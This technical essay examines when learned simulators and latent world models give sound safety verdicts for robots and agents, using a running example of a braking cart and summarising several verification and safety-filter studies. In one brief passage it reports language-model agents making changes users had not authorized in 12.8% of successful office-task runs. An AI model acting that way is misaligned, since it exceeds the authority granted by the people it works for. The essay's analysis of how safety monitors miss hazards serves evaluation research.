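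The simulator can meet this condition by trying every friction coefficient from 0.25 to 0.6 and returning "unsafe" if the cart crosses the line at any of them. The run with μ = 0.3 reproduces the real wet floor, including the measured deceleration, and the simulator fails the design. If the engineers raise the threshold to 6 m/s², the emergency brake engages at every coefficient in the range and the longest stop is 0.83 m, so the simulator passes the new design. Both verdicts are correct, even though the simulator still treats wet and dry floors alike.

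*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) treats observations as part of the state. Its largest example is a simulated robot that steers by 24 distance readings and the direction of its goal. The robot's state is 26 numbers, two for its position and 24 for the readings, so the simulator has to account for everything the policy might react to.

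### Establishing the relation from data

For the cart, we can check condition 2 for all speeds and positions at once with a formula. If we know a system only through recordings, we cannot check every step, so we can establish the relation only with some stated confidence.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with a model that engineers already have and don't change its equations. They add ranges for disturbances, sensor noise and input errors, chosen so that the model's predictions cover every recorded run while staying as narrow as possible. In one test, the real pendulum is 5% longer than the one in the model. The model keeps the wrong length, and the added ranges account for the difference.

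Their method can enforce requirements of different strength. Reachset conformance requires only that each real measurement lie within the range the model predicts for that moment. Trace conformance requires that a single run of the model reproduce the whole sequence of measurements. For example, a model of a pendulum might move to the left or the right and stay there, while the real pendulum switches sides. The model's range at each moment covers both sides, so it includes every real measurement, but no run of the model contains the switch. Reachset conformance is enough to rule out a collision at a given position, but not for a policy that reacts to the switch. Simulation conformance, the strictest requirement, is that a single run reproduce both the internal states and the measurements, which corresponds to adding condition 4 to the relation above.

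The guarantee for new cases is statistical. With 500 recorded runs of the pendulum, Lützow and colleagues show with more than 99.9999% confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new cases. If the model then has no unsafe run, any unsafe real run must be among the cases it fails to cover, so at most 5% of real runs are unsafe. That is far too weak for most safety properties. Coverage of 98% takes about 1,160 runs, and by the same formula 99.9% would take roughly 23,000. These percentages apply to later use only if the recorded runs come from the same distribution. If engineers select test runs that push the system hard, for instance, the percentages apply to that mix of tests and not to ordinary operation.

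Reed and colleagues use a high-confidence simulation relation for a latent model. An encoder compresses the 26 numbers that describe their robot's state to two, and they divide this latent space into cells. The partner of a real state is the cell that contains its encoding. From each cell, the model allows a move to every cell that the real system might reach, given the data and a bound on the error of the learned dynamics. To mark the unsafe cells, they sample points from each obstacle, encode them and draw the smallest convex shape around the encoded points. They then enlarge the shape enough that it contains the whole encoded obstacle with probability at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.00001 in their experiments. The proof is the one given above with "unsafe" replaced by "marked unsafe with probability at least 1 − δ". The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough and that there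 is enough data to learn them, and δ does not include the chance that these assumptions fail.

This method is also overly cautious. In an example with six numbers and one obstacle, it certifies about 47% of the latent space. When Reed and colleagues started runs from the cells the method had marked as certain to fail, about 40% hit the obstacle and the rest reached the goal safely.

### Relations between probabilities

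If the safety property allows the bad event with some small probability, the simulator must include every real step as a possibility and also get the probabilities right or err on the cautious side. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic simulation relation. Its model again consists of cells, but gives each move between cells an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. The relation holds if, for every real state in a cell, the true probabilities lie within the intervals. A verifier then assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow at every step, so the real system is at least as safe as the verifier's result.

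Nazeri and colleagues calculate the intervals from recorded steps. Each step shows where one state in a cell went, and a Lipschitz bound limits how far apart two outcomes can be, given the distance between their starting states. They use this bound to draw a box around each recorded outcome that contains the outcome of every other state in the cell under the same random disturbance. The fraction of boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell gives the lower end of the interval, and the fraction that touch it gives the upper end. The interval is then widened to allow for sampling error. For example, if none of 1,000 boxes touches an unsafe cell, the upper end for that interval alone would be 0.3% at 95% confidence. The actual upper end is higher because the 95% has to cover all the intervals in the model at once.

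More data makes the verdict less pessimistic for the same system. For a pendulum that has to swing itself upright, the guaranteed probability of success was 49% with 1,000 samples for each combination of cell and action, 81% with 5,000 and 91% with 25,000. For a vehicle that has to drive around an obstacle to its goal, the guaranteed probability rose from 27% to 92% with more data. A tester who saw only the 27% might reject a good policy, even though the figure was low mostly because there was too little data.

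The method requires a known Lipschitz bound and disturbances that are independent across state variables. *DARSY* (2026), a software tool that builds similar models, also requires a Lipschitz bound. It draws its samples from a simulator of the system, so its guarantee applies to that simulator. If the simulator is learned, someone still has to relate it to the real system.

A bound of this kind can fail exactly where an accident happens. When a cart hits a wall, its speed drops to zero at once, while a cart that stops a millimetre short is unaffected. Aguilar Martín points out that such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. A model that assumes a finite constant might rule out the crash because no data point was close enough to indicate it.

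Some methods give the simulator a safety margin instead of more possible runs. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) uses a simulation function to bound how far a real system can drift from a simple model, and adds a matching margin to the constraint. In simulation, a quadrotor avoided obstacles in a cluttered space by following a constraint computed for the simple model. Simulation functions are hard to derive by hand for complex systems, and the paper leaves learning them from data to future work. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise recommends a stricter constraint in the simplified model to make up for the mismatch. How much stricter depends on how closely the real system's inner controller follows its commands.

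### Refinement by counterexamples

A first version of a simulator is usually too optimistic in some places and too pessimistic in others. Counterexamples help developers correct both problems. When the real system has an unsafe run that the simulator lacks, developers must expand the simulator to allow it. They can also remove unsafe runs that the real system could never produce, which avoids false alarms.

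Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, added behaviour to a surrogate that was too optimistic. They worked with cars in Webots, a detailed driving simulator that took the place of the real system. In one task, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind, and a neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images. The surrogate replaced the network with a simple rule. Their procedure repeated these steps:

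1. Find settings for the controller that are safe in the surrogate.
2. Search the detailed simulator for runs in which that controller causes an accident.
3. Widen the surrogate's range of distance estimates until it covers the estimates in those runs, and start again.

In the first surrogate, the network's estimates were always correct. The resulting controller relied on any estimate below 25 m. The search found runs in which the network estimated distant cones to be within 25 m, so the car slowed too early and the car behind ran into it. After the surrogate was widened once, only a few accidents remained, all involving a broken-down car close in colour to the cones. After a second widening, the controller relied only on estimates below 16.5 m, and the search found no more accidents. The whole process used 40 counterexamples.

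The finished surrogate leaves out both the colour of the broken-down car and the car behind. It accounts for the effect of colour by allowing a wider range of estimates, much as the cart simulator accounts for the wet floor by allowing a range of friction coefficients. But it cannot represent a rear-end collision, so the only evidence about that hazard comes from the search in the detailed simulator. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a controller is safe. They also assume that the surrogate has no error in conditions that no counterexample has reached.

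Rare hazards make this a serious limitation, just as they do for road tests. In one setting that Aguilar Martín tested, only 0.24% of random runs touched a wall. At that rate, a hundred independent runs would all miss the wall 79% of the time, and a thousand would all miss it 9% of the time. Yet a planner that used a simulator without the wall drove the cart into it in every episode, because the simulator predicted a large reward on the other side.

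Finding the counterexample may not be enough either, because the simulator has to learn the right rule from it. When the recorded runs included contact with a wall or a similar stop, GPT-5-generation language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the hazard was a two-dimensional region, such as a disc, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule. A sound verdict doesn't require the exact rule, since a larger forbidden region that contains the disc would be enough. But forbidding only the recorded points of contact gives no protection a few centimetres away.

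Reed and colleagues reduced pessimism by splitting cells. Their method leaves a cell undecided if some of its possible runs succeed and others fail. Smaller cells contain fewer real states and so allow fewer spurious runs. For the robot described by 26 numbers, ten rounds of splitting took two hours, and they certified about 48% of the latent space.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making such checks a permanent part of learning. In an example from this research agenda, a warehouse delivery robot discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that use the route. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This default is better for soundness than the one in the surrogate of Ghosh and colleagues, because the verifier withholds the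 verdict "safe" when data is missing.

### Properties that do not carry over

A simulation relation that protects a safety property may not protect a requirement that something good eventually happens. Suppose the cart has to reach a charging plate 1.6 to 1.9 m beyond the braking point, with a wall at 2 m. The simulator with μ = 0.25 predicts a stop on the plate, at 1.84 m. The real cart doesn't hit the wall either, but it stops at 0.77 m on the dry floor and 1.53 m on the wet one, so it never reaches the plate. Condition 3 protects only the label "unsafe", so a simulated cart on the plate can be paired with a real cart that is far from it. A real cart with jammed wheels would also meet every condition, because the relation doesn't require the real system to take the steps that the simulator takes.

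Reed and colleagues therefore add a separate condition for goals. Every real state that a goal cell represents must also be in the goal, again with high confidence. The trace conformance of Lützow and colleagues also carries over requirements to reach a goal if the goal is defined by measured outputs, because the model has to reproduce the real measurements themselves.

A learned model may not give a useful guarantee for a requirement with no time limit, even a safety requirement. Nazeri and colleagues note that a finite dataset cannot distinguish an impossible move from a possible one that nobody recorded, so their model allows every move with some small probability. This makes some long-run objectives trivial. For example, if the model has to allow a 0.01% chance of a collision at each step, the guaranteed probability of avoiding one is still 99% after 100 steps, but it falls towards zero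 as the run continues.

Secrecy fails to carry over for a different reason. Suppose a hospital robot brings medicine to patients through either of two corridors, and nobody in the building should be able to tell from its route which patients are infectious. In the simulator, the robot may take either corridor for any patient, so the route reveals nothing. The real robot always takes the left corridor for infectious patients and the right for everyone else, so anyone who watches it can tell which patients are infectious. Yet every real delivery has a matching run in the simulator, with the same patient and route, and all four conditions hold.

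The leak is the difference between deliveries to different patients, so no single delivery is a leak. The diagnosis stays hidden in the simulator only because the simulator includes deliveries that the real robot never makes. For the simulator's verdict on secrecy to hold for the real robot, the matching would have to work in both directions, so that the real robot could also take any route the simulator allows for a patient.

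## What a simulator can leave out without hiding a hazard

The simulator of the hospital robot gave the wrong verdict on secrecy because it included deliveries that never happen. A simulator that assigned every event in the hospital its true probability would avoid this mistake, but nobody could build one. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) argue in *AI in a vat* that such a simulator is unnecessary, because a test environment only has to reproduce how an agent's actions lead to the outcomes that reach the agent. A test of a simple robot, for example, can leave out quantum effects, which the robot cannot detect, and most of the planet, which it cannot reach.

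### Simulating only what reaches the agent

Rosas and colleagues call the statistical relation between actions and outcomes an interface. It gives the probability

*p*(*y*₀, …, *y*ₜ | *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ)

of every sequence of outcomes *y* for every sequence of actions *a*. An outcome might be a camera image together with a reward. Outcomes can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) calls an interface with this property causal, which is a much weaker requirement than causal faithfulness.

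If a simulator has the same interface as the real system, every policy receives each possible history with the same probability in both, so it behaves the same way. This includes policies that react to the television static, so the simulator has to generate any static that the robot's camera picks up.

A transducer is a machine with a memory that produces an interface step by step. Given an action *a* and a memory state *s*, it returns an outcome *y* and moves to a new memory state *s*′ with probability κ(*y*, *s*′ | *a*, *s*). The simplest transducer stores the entire history, so its memory keeps growing. To shrink it, one can merge any two histories that give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under every future sequence of actions, which produces the ε-transducer. A model of the interface is predictive if its memory contains only information from past actions and outcomes.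 Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model.

Suppose the cart's floor is wet on half of all runs and doesn't change during a run. At each step the agent either coasts or taps the brake, and a tap reveals whether the wheels grip. If we ignore position and speed, there are 2,047 possible histories after ten steps, but the ε-transducer needs only three memory states: "no tap yet", "grips" and "slips". A smaller transducer produces the same interface with two states, dry and wet, and picks one at random at the start. It isn't predictive, because its memory contains the state of the floor before any tap has revealed it.

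For some interfaces, the model can be compressed further if it may use negative numbers in place of probabilities. It still gives the correct outcome probabilities, but its memory states no longer describe anything that could happen, and nobody can generate a run of them to inspect. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

The trade-off matters after an accident, when an investigator wants to work backwards. Rosas and colleagues call a transducer reversible if it can also run from later states to earlier ones and still produce the same interface. This requires that, once we know the later state and the action taken at that step, the other actions give no further information about the earlier state. Many transducers are not reversible. An investigator can still use one to calculate how likely each starting state was, given everything that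 happened afterwards, but only if the model keeps the relevant states separate. Suppose a floor can become wet because a pipe leaked or because a cleaner mopped it, and the cause doesn't affect anything the agent later receives. The ε-transducer then has a single state for both. That state is enough to predict crashes, but an investigator who traces a crash back through the model's states can learn only that the floor was wet, not whether a pipe had leaked.

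### Harm that the agent never observes

So far, the argument only guarantees that a policy acts the same way in the simulator as in reality. A safety verdict also depends on what those actions do to the world. Suppose the cart leaks oil that its sensors can't detect, and it never drives over the same spot twice. A simulator without the oil reproduces the cart's interface exactly but can't predict that someone will slip.

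Tests of software agents give some evidence of how often harm goes unseen in this way. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia and Neekhra (2026) used a language model to judge runs from the record of what the agent did and said, and separately from the state of the environment. In two test environments, judging from the record alone found 53% of confirmed harms, and combining the two judgements found 94%. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the figures were 67% and 77%. These gaps probably overstate how much harm is absent from the interface, because a judge can also overlook harm that is plain in the record. Even so, they make it hard to defend the premise that all harm appears in the interface.

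Adding a model of the agent doesn't help by itself. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) constructs the smallest predictive models of the environment, the agent and the two together, but all three consist of actions and observations, so none of them includes the oil.

A better remedy is to widen the definition of an outcome. Rosas and colleagues let an outcome combine an observation with a reward, and their proofs don't require the policy to use all of it. A tester can therefore add a marker for the bad event to each outcome and withhold the marker from the policy. Two histories that lead to different risks then need different memory states, and the simulator has to represent the oil or something equivalent. But training such a simulator requires a record of where people slipped, and somebody has to collect it because the robot's own logs don't contain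 that harm.

### Enough for the task but not for safety

Many learned simulators leave out far more than an interface model would, because their developers train them mainly to predict reward. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the theory behind this approach. Two models are value-equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A Bellman update estimates how good it is to take action *a* in state *s* from the immediate reward *r* and the value *v* of the states that may follow:

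*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where γ discounts later rewards and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. (For a policy, one averages this over the actions it might choose.) The transition probabilities *P* enter only through the sum, so very different models can be value-equivalent. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more and more models, until only the true dynamics remain.

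The best-known example is MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Its developers trained it to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not the next position or image. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero under a weaker condition, exact policy-value matching, which requires only that the model give each chosen policy its correct value.

Reward may not depend on the hazard that a safety verdict is about. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery through either of two aisles, and people work in one of them. A value-equivalent model can merge the aisles because they are worth the same. The robot still delivers as many boxes, but the model can't predict whether it will hit anyone. Wang and colleagues call this the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. Training the model to also predict a safety cost would separate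 the aisles, but only if the cost covers the hazard.

Even a model's value predictions can be wrong for a new policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of trained MuZero models with the true environments, using 30 agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Over a few steps, the models predicted the value of the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly, but errors grew over longer horizons and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. On the two control tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. Safety testers, similarly, often have to judge a policy with a simulator trained on a different policy's data.

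MuZero performs well despite these errors partly because its search mostly tries actions close to its usual behaviour, where its model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this bias from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely on two of the three tasks. A test that deliberately tries unusual actions also relies on the model where it is less accurate.

### High reward with poor predictions

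Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider looked for the same gap in three newer families of latent models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, so it needs a separate planner to perform a task. The researchers trained each model on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and reaching a target with a two-part arm. Some versions received the true physical state as input, and others images.

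To test the predictions, they recorded 1,000 runs with random actions for each task. They gave each model the start of a run and the actions that followed, and had it predict the latent states without further observations. Latent rollout consistency measures how well these predictions match the latent states the encoder assigns to what really happened. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average over all runs.

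The table gives some of the results for the pole on the cart, where 30 steps last less than a second.

| Model and input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95% | 82% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

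TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward with one image and the true velocities as with the true state, although its predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps. LeWM, by contrast, predicted accurately from the same input but earned little reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of the task-trained models may contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the dynamics. A controller also gets a new observation after every real step and can correct its course before errors accumulate, but a simulated safety test gets no such observations.

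The random actions may have put the task-trained models at a disadvantage, because those models had learned mostly from their own behaviour. But versions with the true state faced the same actions and did much better. Part of the difference came from errors in velocity. The researchers could recover positions from the latent states with small errors, but they recovered velocities less accurately, especially in models that had only images. Errors in predicted velocity were also greatest when things moved fast. For the cart on the wet floor, a simulator that underestimated a speed of 3 m/s as 2.6 m/s would predict a stop in 1.15 m instead of 1.53 m and pass a policy that crosses the line.

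Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider didn't test any safety verdicts, so their results don't show how many the models would get wrong. A model could score badly because it mispredicts details that don't affect safety. It could also score well and still miss a rare hazard, because the measure gives more weight to parts of the latent state that vary a lot between runs. A part that changed only when the hazard was present would hardly affect the score.

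An agent can succeed at a task and still cause harm, even when no simulator is involved. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal, the agent also made changes the user had not authorized.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

A latent simulator computes its verdict from the latent state. If the encoder assigns the same latent state to a safe situation and an unsafe one, both get the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A more elaborate check doesn't help, since it receives the same input in both cases. For example, the simulator trained on the dry floor assigns the same latent state to the cart 1.2 m from the line whether or not braking there is safe.

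Sometimes a monitor could detect the difference from the history. Once the cart brakes, it slows down less on the wet floor, so the prediction is visibly off. But *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a case where no such sign appears. A cart without friction balances a pole, and the encoder records only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. These don't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can predict them exactly. In one run the cart starts at rest in the middle of the track, and in another it starts 1.5 m off centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The pole moves identically in both. The second cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the first after 9 seconds, at opposite ends. Between those times only the first cart is still on the track, but every latent state, action and prediction error is the same in both runs.

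The set of all real states that share a latent state *z* is the fiber of *z*. Mootz and colleagues measure how much safety can vary within it. Let *h*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, and choose a reference state *x_z* in each fiber. The fiber defect

*D*(*z*) = sup [*h*(*x_z*) − *h*(*x*)]

is the largest drop in the margin from the reference state to any other state in the fiber that the system can reach. For the cart, we can take *h* to be the distance that will be left before the line if it brakes now. With the dry floor as the reference, the margin falls from 43 cm to −33 cm, so the defect is about 76 cm. A tester who had only the dry-floor simulator could still get sound verdicts on both floors by requiring a predicted margin of at least 76 cm.

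Their main theorem generalizes this. If the latent estimate of the margin is no higher than the true margin in each reference state, then the true margin is at least the estimate minus the fiber defect. A second allowance covers the error of the latent dynamics over time. If the defect is infinite, as it is for the encoder that ignores the cart's position, no finite allowance is enough.

Ordinary measures of accuracy don't reveal the defect. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders for the same cart and pole, half of them with a requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. The requirement reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the highest possible margin is 1, but the average model error was somewhat higher with it. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so success at the task didn't distinguish the two groups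 either. The estimated bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the requirement, and for none of the 29 trained without it that kept the cart on the track. All these figures are estimated from samples, so they can help in choosing an encoder but don't certify one.

### Overlap, and three ways to train an encoder

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and the safety margin, but developers often have only recorded steps labeled safe or unsafe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure that works with such data in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They study safety filters, which are programs that check each proposed action during operation and replace it with a backup, such as braking, if it looks unsafe. They call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe from some states in the fiber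 and unsafe from others.

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so contaminated fibers don't show up directly in the data. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

The twelve transitions in this table come from carts that approach at 3 m/s on a wet or dry floor. The latent state includes position and speed but not whether the floor is wet, so wet and dry transitions from the same braking point share one cell.

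| Braking point before the line | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 4 (3 dry, 1 wet) | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 3 (dry) | 1 (wet) |
| 1.0 m | 1 (dry) | 2 (wet) |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 1 (dry) |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts nothing unsafe must refuse the last three rows, which contain 4 of the 8 safe transitions. It can accept every other row, so the overlap, 50%, is the lowest share of safe transitions it can refuse. The same reasoning works for any table, because such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition and can accept all the others. If the latent state also included the floor, the two mixed rows would each split into a wet row and a dry row, and the overlap would be zero.

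The result depends on the size of the cells. If each cell held only one transition, every encoder would have zero overlap, so comparisons only make sense at the same resolution. The minimum also applies only to the recorded data and to filters that make one decision per cell. A trained classifier can do better by making distinctions within a cell, but it can't separate two states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

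Mootz and colleagues compared three existing filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball has to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The ball's sensors give its position and speed, but only the camera shows the block. The first design trains a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model. The third doesn't change the world model and trains a separate encoder only on the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that here limits the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts to about 2%. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

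| | Classifier on world model | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model received images that showed the block, but its latent state kept almost no information about it. In 116 of the 600 pairs, the first filter accepted the action in both scenes, including the one where the ball would hit something. Its overall error rate was still the intended 2%, because most unsafe actions involved the walls. An error rate averaged over all hazards can therefore meet its target even when the simulator has left one of them out.

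With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter. The encoder also cut the share of runs that ended against the block from 11% to 1%, and against a wall from 37% to 6%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, but partly because they stopped the ball before it got anywhere. These results come from only one maze and one world model, so they are limited evidence for other settings. The second design's poor result is somewhat surprising, and a different balance between the two training goals might have improved it.

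### Wax and rice

A separate encoder can recover the block because the camera shows it, but no encoder can recover a fact from sensors that never recorded it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a real robot arm and two kitchen tasks.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and thermal images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. They then derived a safety filter from each model. The robot's normal policy was to leave the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the ordinary camera failed to prevent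 overheating in 85% of its trials.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it was allowed to spill at most five grains. Kim and colleagues added a touch sensor to the robot's finger. They trained on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle, then compared the models' predictions as the robot poured from a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for one.

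Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. The failure with the wax is an estimation gap, because the camera doesn't show whether the wax is currently too hot. The failure with the rice is a prediction gap, because a spill is easy to see once it happens but hard to predict without knowing whether the bottle is full.

To detect an estimation gap, they measure the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*:

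*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

*H*(*Y*), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is before the observation, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by *H*(*Y*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on this share by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. For the wax, the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty, the thermal camera 80% and both together 85%. The cameras were much closer in accuracy, at 87% for the ordinary one and 97% for the thermal one. Accuracy can mislead when unsafe moments are rare, because a classifier that always outputs "safe" is right most of the time but provides no information.

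This measure doesn't detect a prediction gap. For the rice, the camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had occurred. Kim and colleagues therefore also let the models predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Overall, the two rice models looked almost equally good, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right three times out of four.

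The same test helps explain the failure with the wax. The camera-only model rarely predicted "safe" wrongly, and its usual mistake was a false alarm. In one recorded run, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan away. A filter that relies on such a model has little basis for choosing to lift the pan, because lifting appears no better than waiting. In this case, the false alarms about lifting the pan led to the wax overheating.

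One remedy was to use the thermal camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received ordinary images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its encoder's output still removed 15% of the uncertainty about the current label, no more than before. But the model predicted the consequences of actions much better, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so for this task it was enough to learn that lifting the pan reduces the danger. The filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras, presumably because it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

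For the rice, they left the models unchanged and used conformal calibration to choose a stricter threshold for stopping, aiming to let through no more than about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. Both controllers then spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, which is close to the target but hardly safe. With an empty bottle, where nothing could spill, the controller with touch allowed the pour in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only controller in 9. Engineers who build a simulator for testing can often avoid blocking so many safe actions, because they can put extra sensors in the laboratory even if the finished robot will not have them.

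## When a simulator must predict the effects of actions correctly

Developers often train simulators on existing logs of people at work, and these workers react to things that the logs leave out. They take a risky action mostly when it happens to be safe, so a simulator trained on the logs can end up rating the action as safe in general. Extra sensors improve new recordings but can't add the missing information to old ones.

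### A log that leaves out the floor

Suppose operators drive the cart and always brake 1.2 m before the line. The floor is wet on 30% of runs. On a dry floor, the operators always approach at 3 m/s. On a wet floor, they slow to 2.5 m/s on 95% of runs and approach at 3 m/s on the other 5%. The log contains the speed and whether the cart crossed the line, but not whether the floor was wet.

The cart stops in time on a wet or dry floor at 2.5 m/s, but at 3 m/s it overruns the line if the floor is wet. In 1,000 typical runs, the operators drive fast on a dry floor 700 times, fast on a wet floor 15 times and slowly on a wet floor 285 times. The log therefore contains 15 overruns in 715 fast runs, or 2.1%, and a simulator trained on it learns this rate. But a policy that always drives at 3 m/s will overrun whenever the floor is wet, which is 30% of the time. If the safety property allows overruns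 on up to 5% of runs, the simulator gives a false-safe verdict.

Testing the simulator on more runs from the same log wouldn't expose the mistake, and a larger log would only make the 2.1% more precise. The simulator is right about the operators' own driving. They drive fast on 71.5% of runs, and 2.1% of those is 1.5% of all runs, which matches their actual overrun rate. But a policy that drives fast on the same share of runs, chosen at random, overruns on 21% of all runs, while the simulator still predicts 1.5%. The simulator is therefore sound if the declared task contains only the operators' driving, but adding either of the new policies makes it unsound.

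With the floor on record, the developers could correct the estimate by backdoor adjustment. They would calculate the overrun rate separately for each floor and weight it by how often that floor occurs:

*P*(overrun | do(3 m/s)) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 30%.

The uncorrected estimate weights each floor condition by how often it occurs among the fast runs, 98% of which were on a dry floor. The correction also depends on the 15 fast runs on a wet floor, because without them the log would contain no evidence about that combination.

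### From verdicts to interventions to mechanisms

The cart's log makes a good case for causal faithfulness, but the general argument has several steps, and each is open to objection.

Engineers test a policy because they intend to put it in charge, and it will act differently from whoever produced the training data. The verdict therefore concerns what would happen if the actions changed. But a company that wants to know how many overruns to expect next year from the same operators needs only a forecast of existing behaviour.

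To predict what would happen if the actions changed, a simulator needs the interventional probability *P*(overrun | do(3 m/s)) rather than *P*(overrun | 3 m/s). But the two are often equal. If the operators had chosen their speed by tossing a coin, the log would have shown 30% overruns at 3 m/s. Ordinary prediction would then give a developer the correct effects of actions. It also does so when the log comes from a robot whose program uses only recorded inputs, provided that the simulator receives those inputs too. But the developer can't tell from the log alone whether the actions were chosen in one of these ways. For the cart, someone would have to ask the operators why they slow down.

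The next step in the argument is that a simulator can be relied on for a correct verdict only if it predicts the effects of interventions correctly. The objection is stronger here, because a verdict only has to fall on the right side of a limit. The simulator that always used a friction coefficient of 0.25 missed the effect of water and was still sound for crossing the line. Caution can also make up for having no record of whether the floor was wet. Nobody can tell from the log what would have happened if the operators had driven fast on the 285 slow runs. A tester who assumes the worst counts all of them as overruns and gets (15 + 285)/1,000, or 30%. No hidden variable could make the true rate higher, as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones. In this example the true rate is also 30%, because every slow run was on a wet floor. With a limit of 5%, the tester would refuse to pass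 the policy without knowing about the water.

Even if all of these steps are right, they don't show that the simulator must reproduce the real system's mechanism. They concern only the interventions in the declared task, whereas a mechanism determines the response to every intervention. For example, a cart's stopping distance is *d* = *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Measuring stops on one floor gives the product μ*g*, which is enough to predict the stopping distance from any speed on that floor. The separate values matter only when one changes without the other, as *g* would on the Moon. The economist Jacob Marschak argued similarly in 1953 that many policy questions depend only on combinations of a model's parameters, which are often easier to estimate than the parameters themselves.

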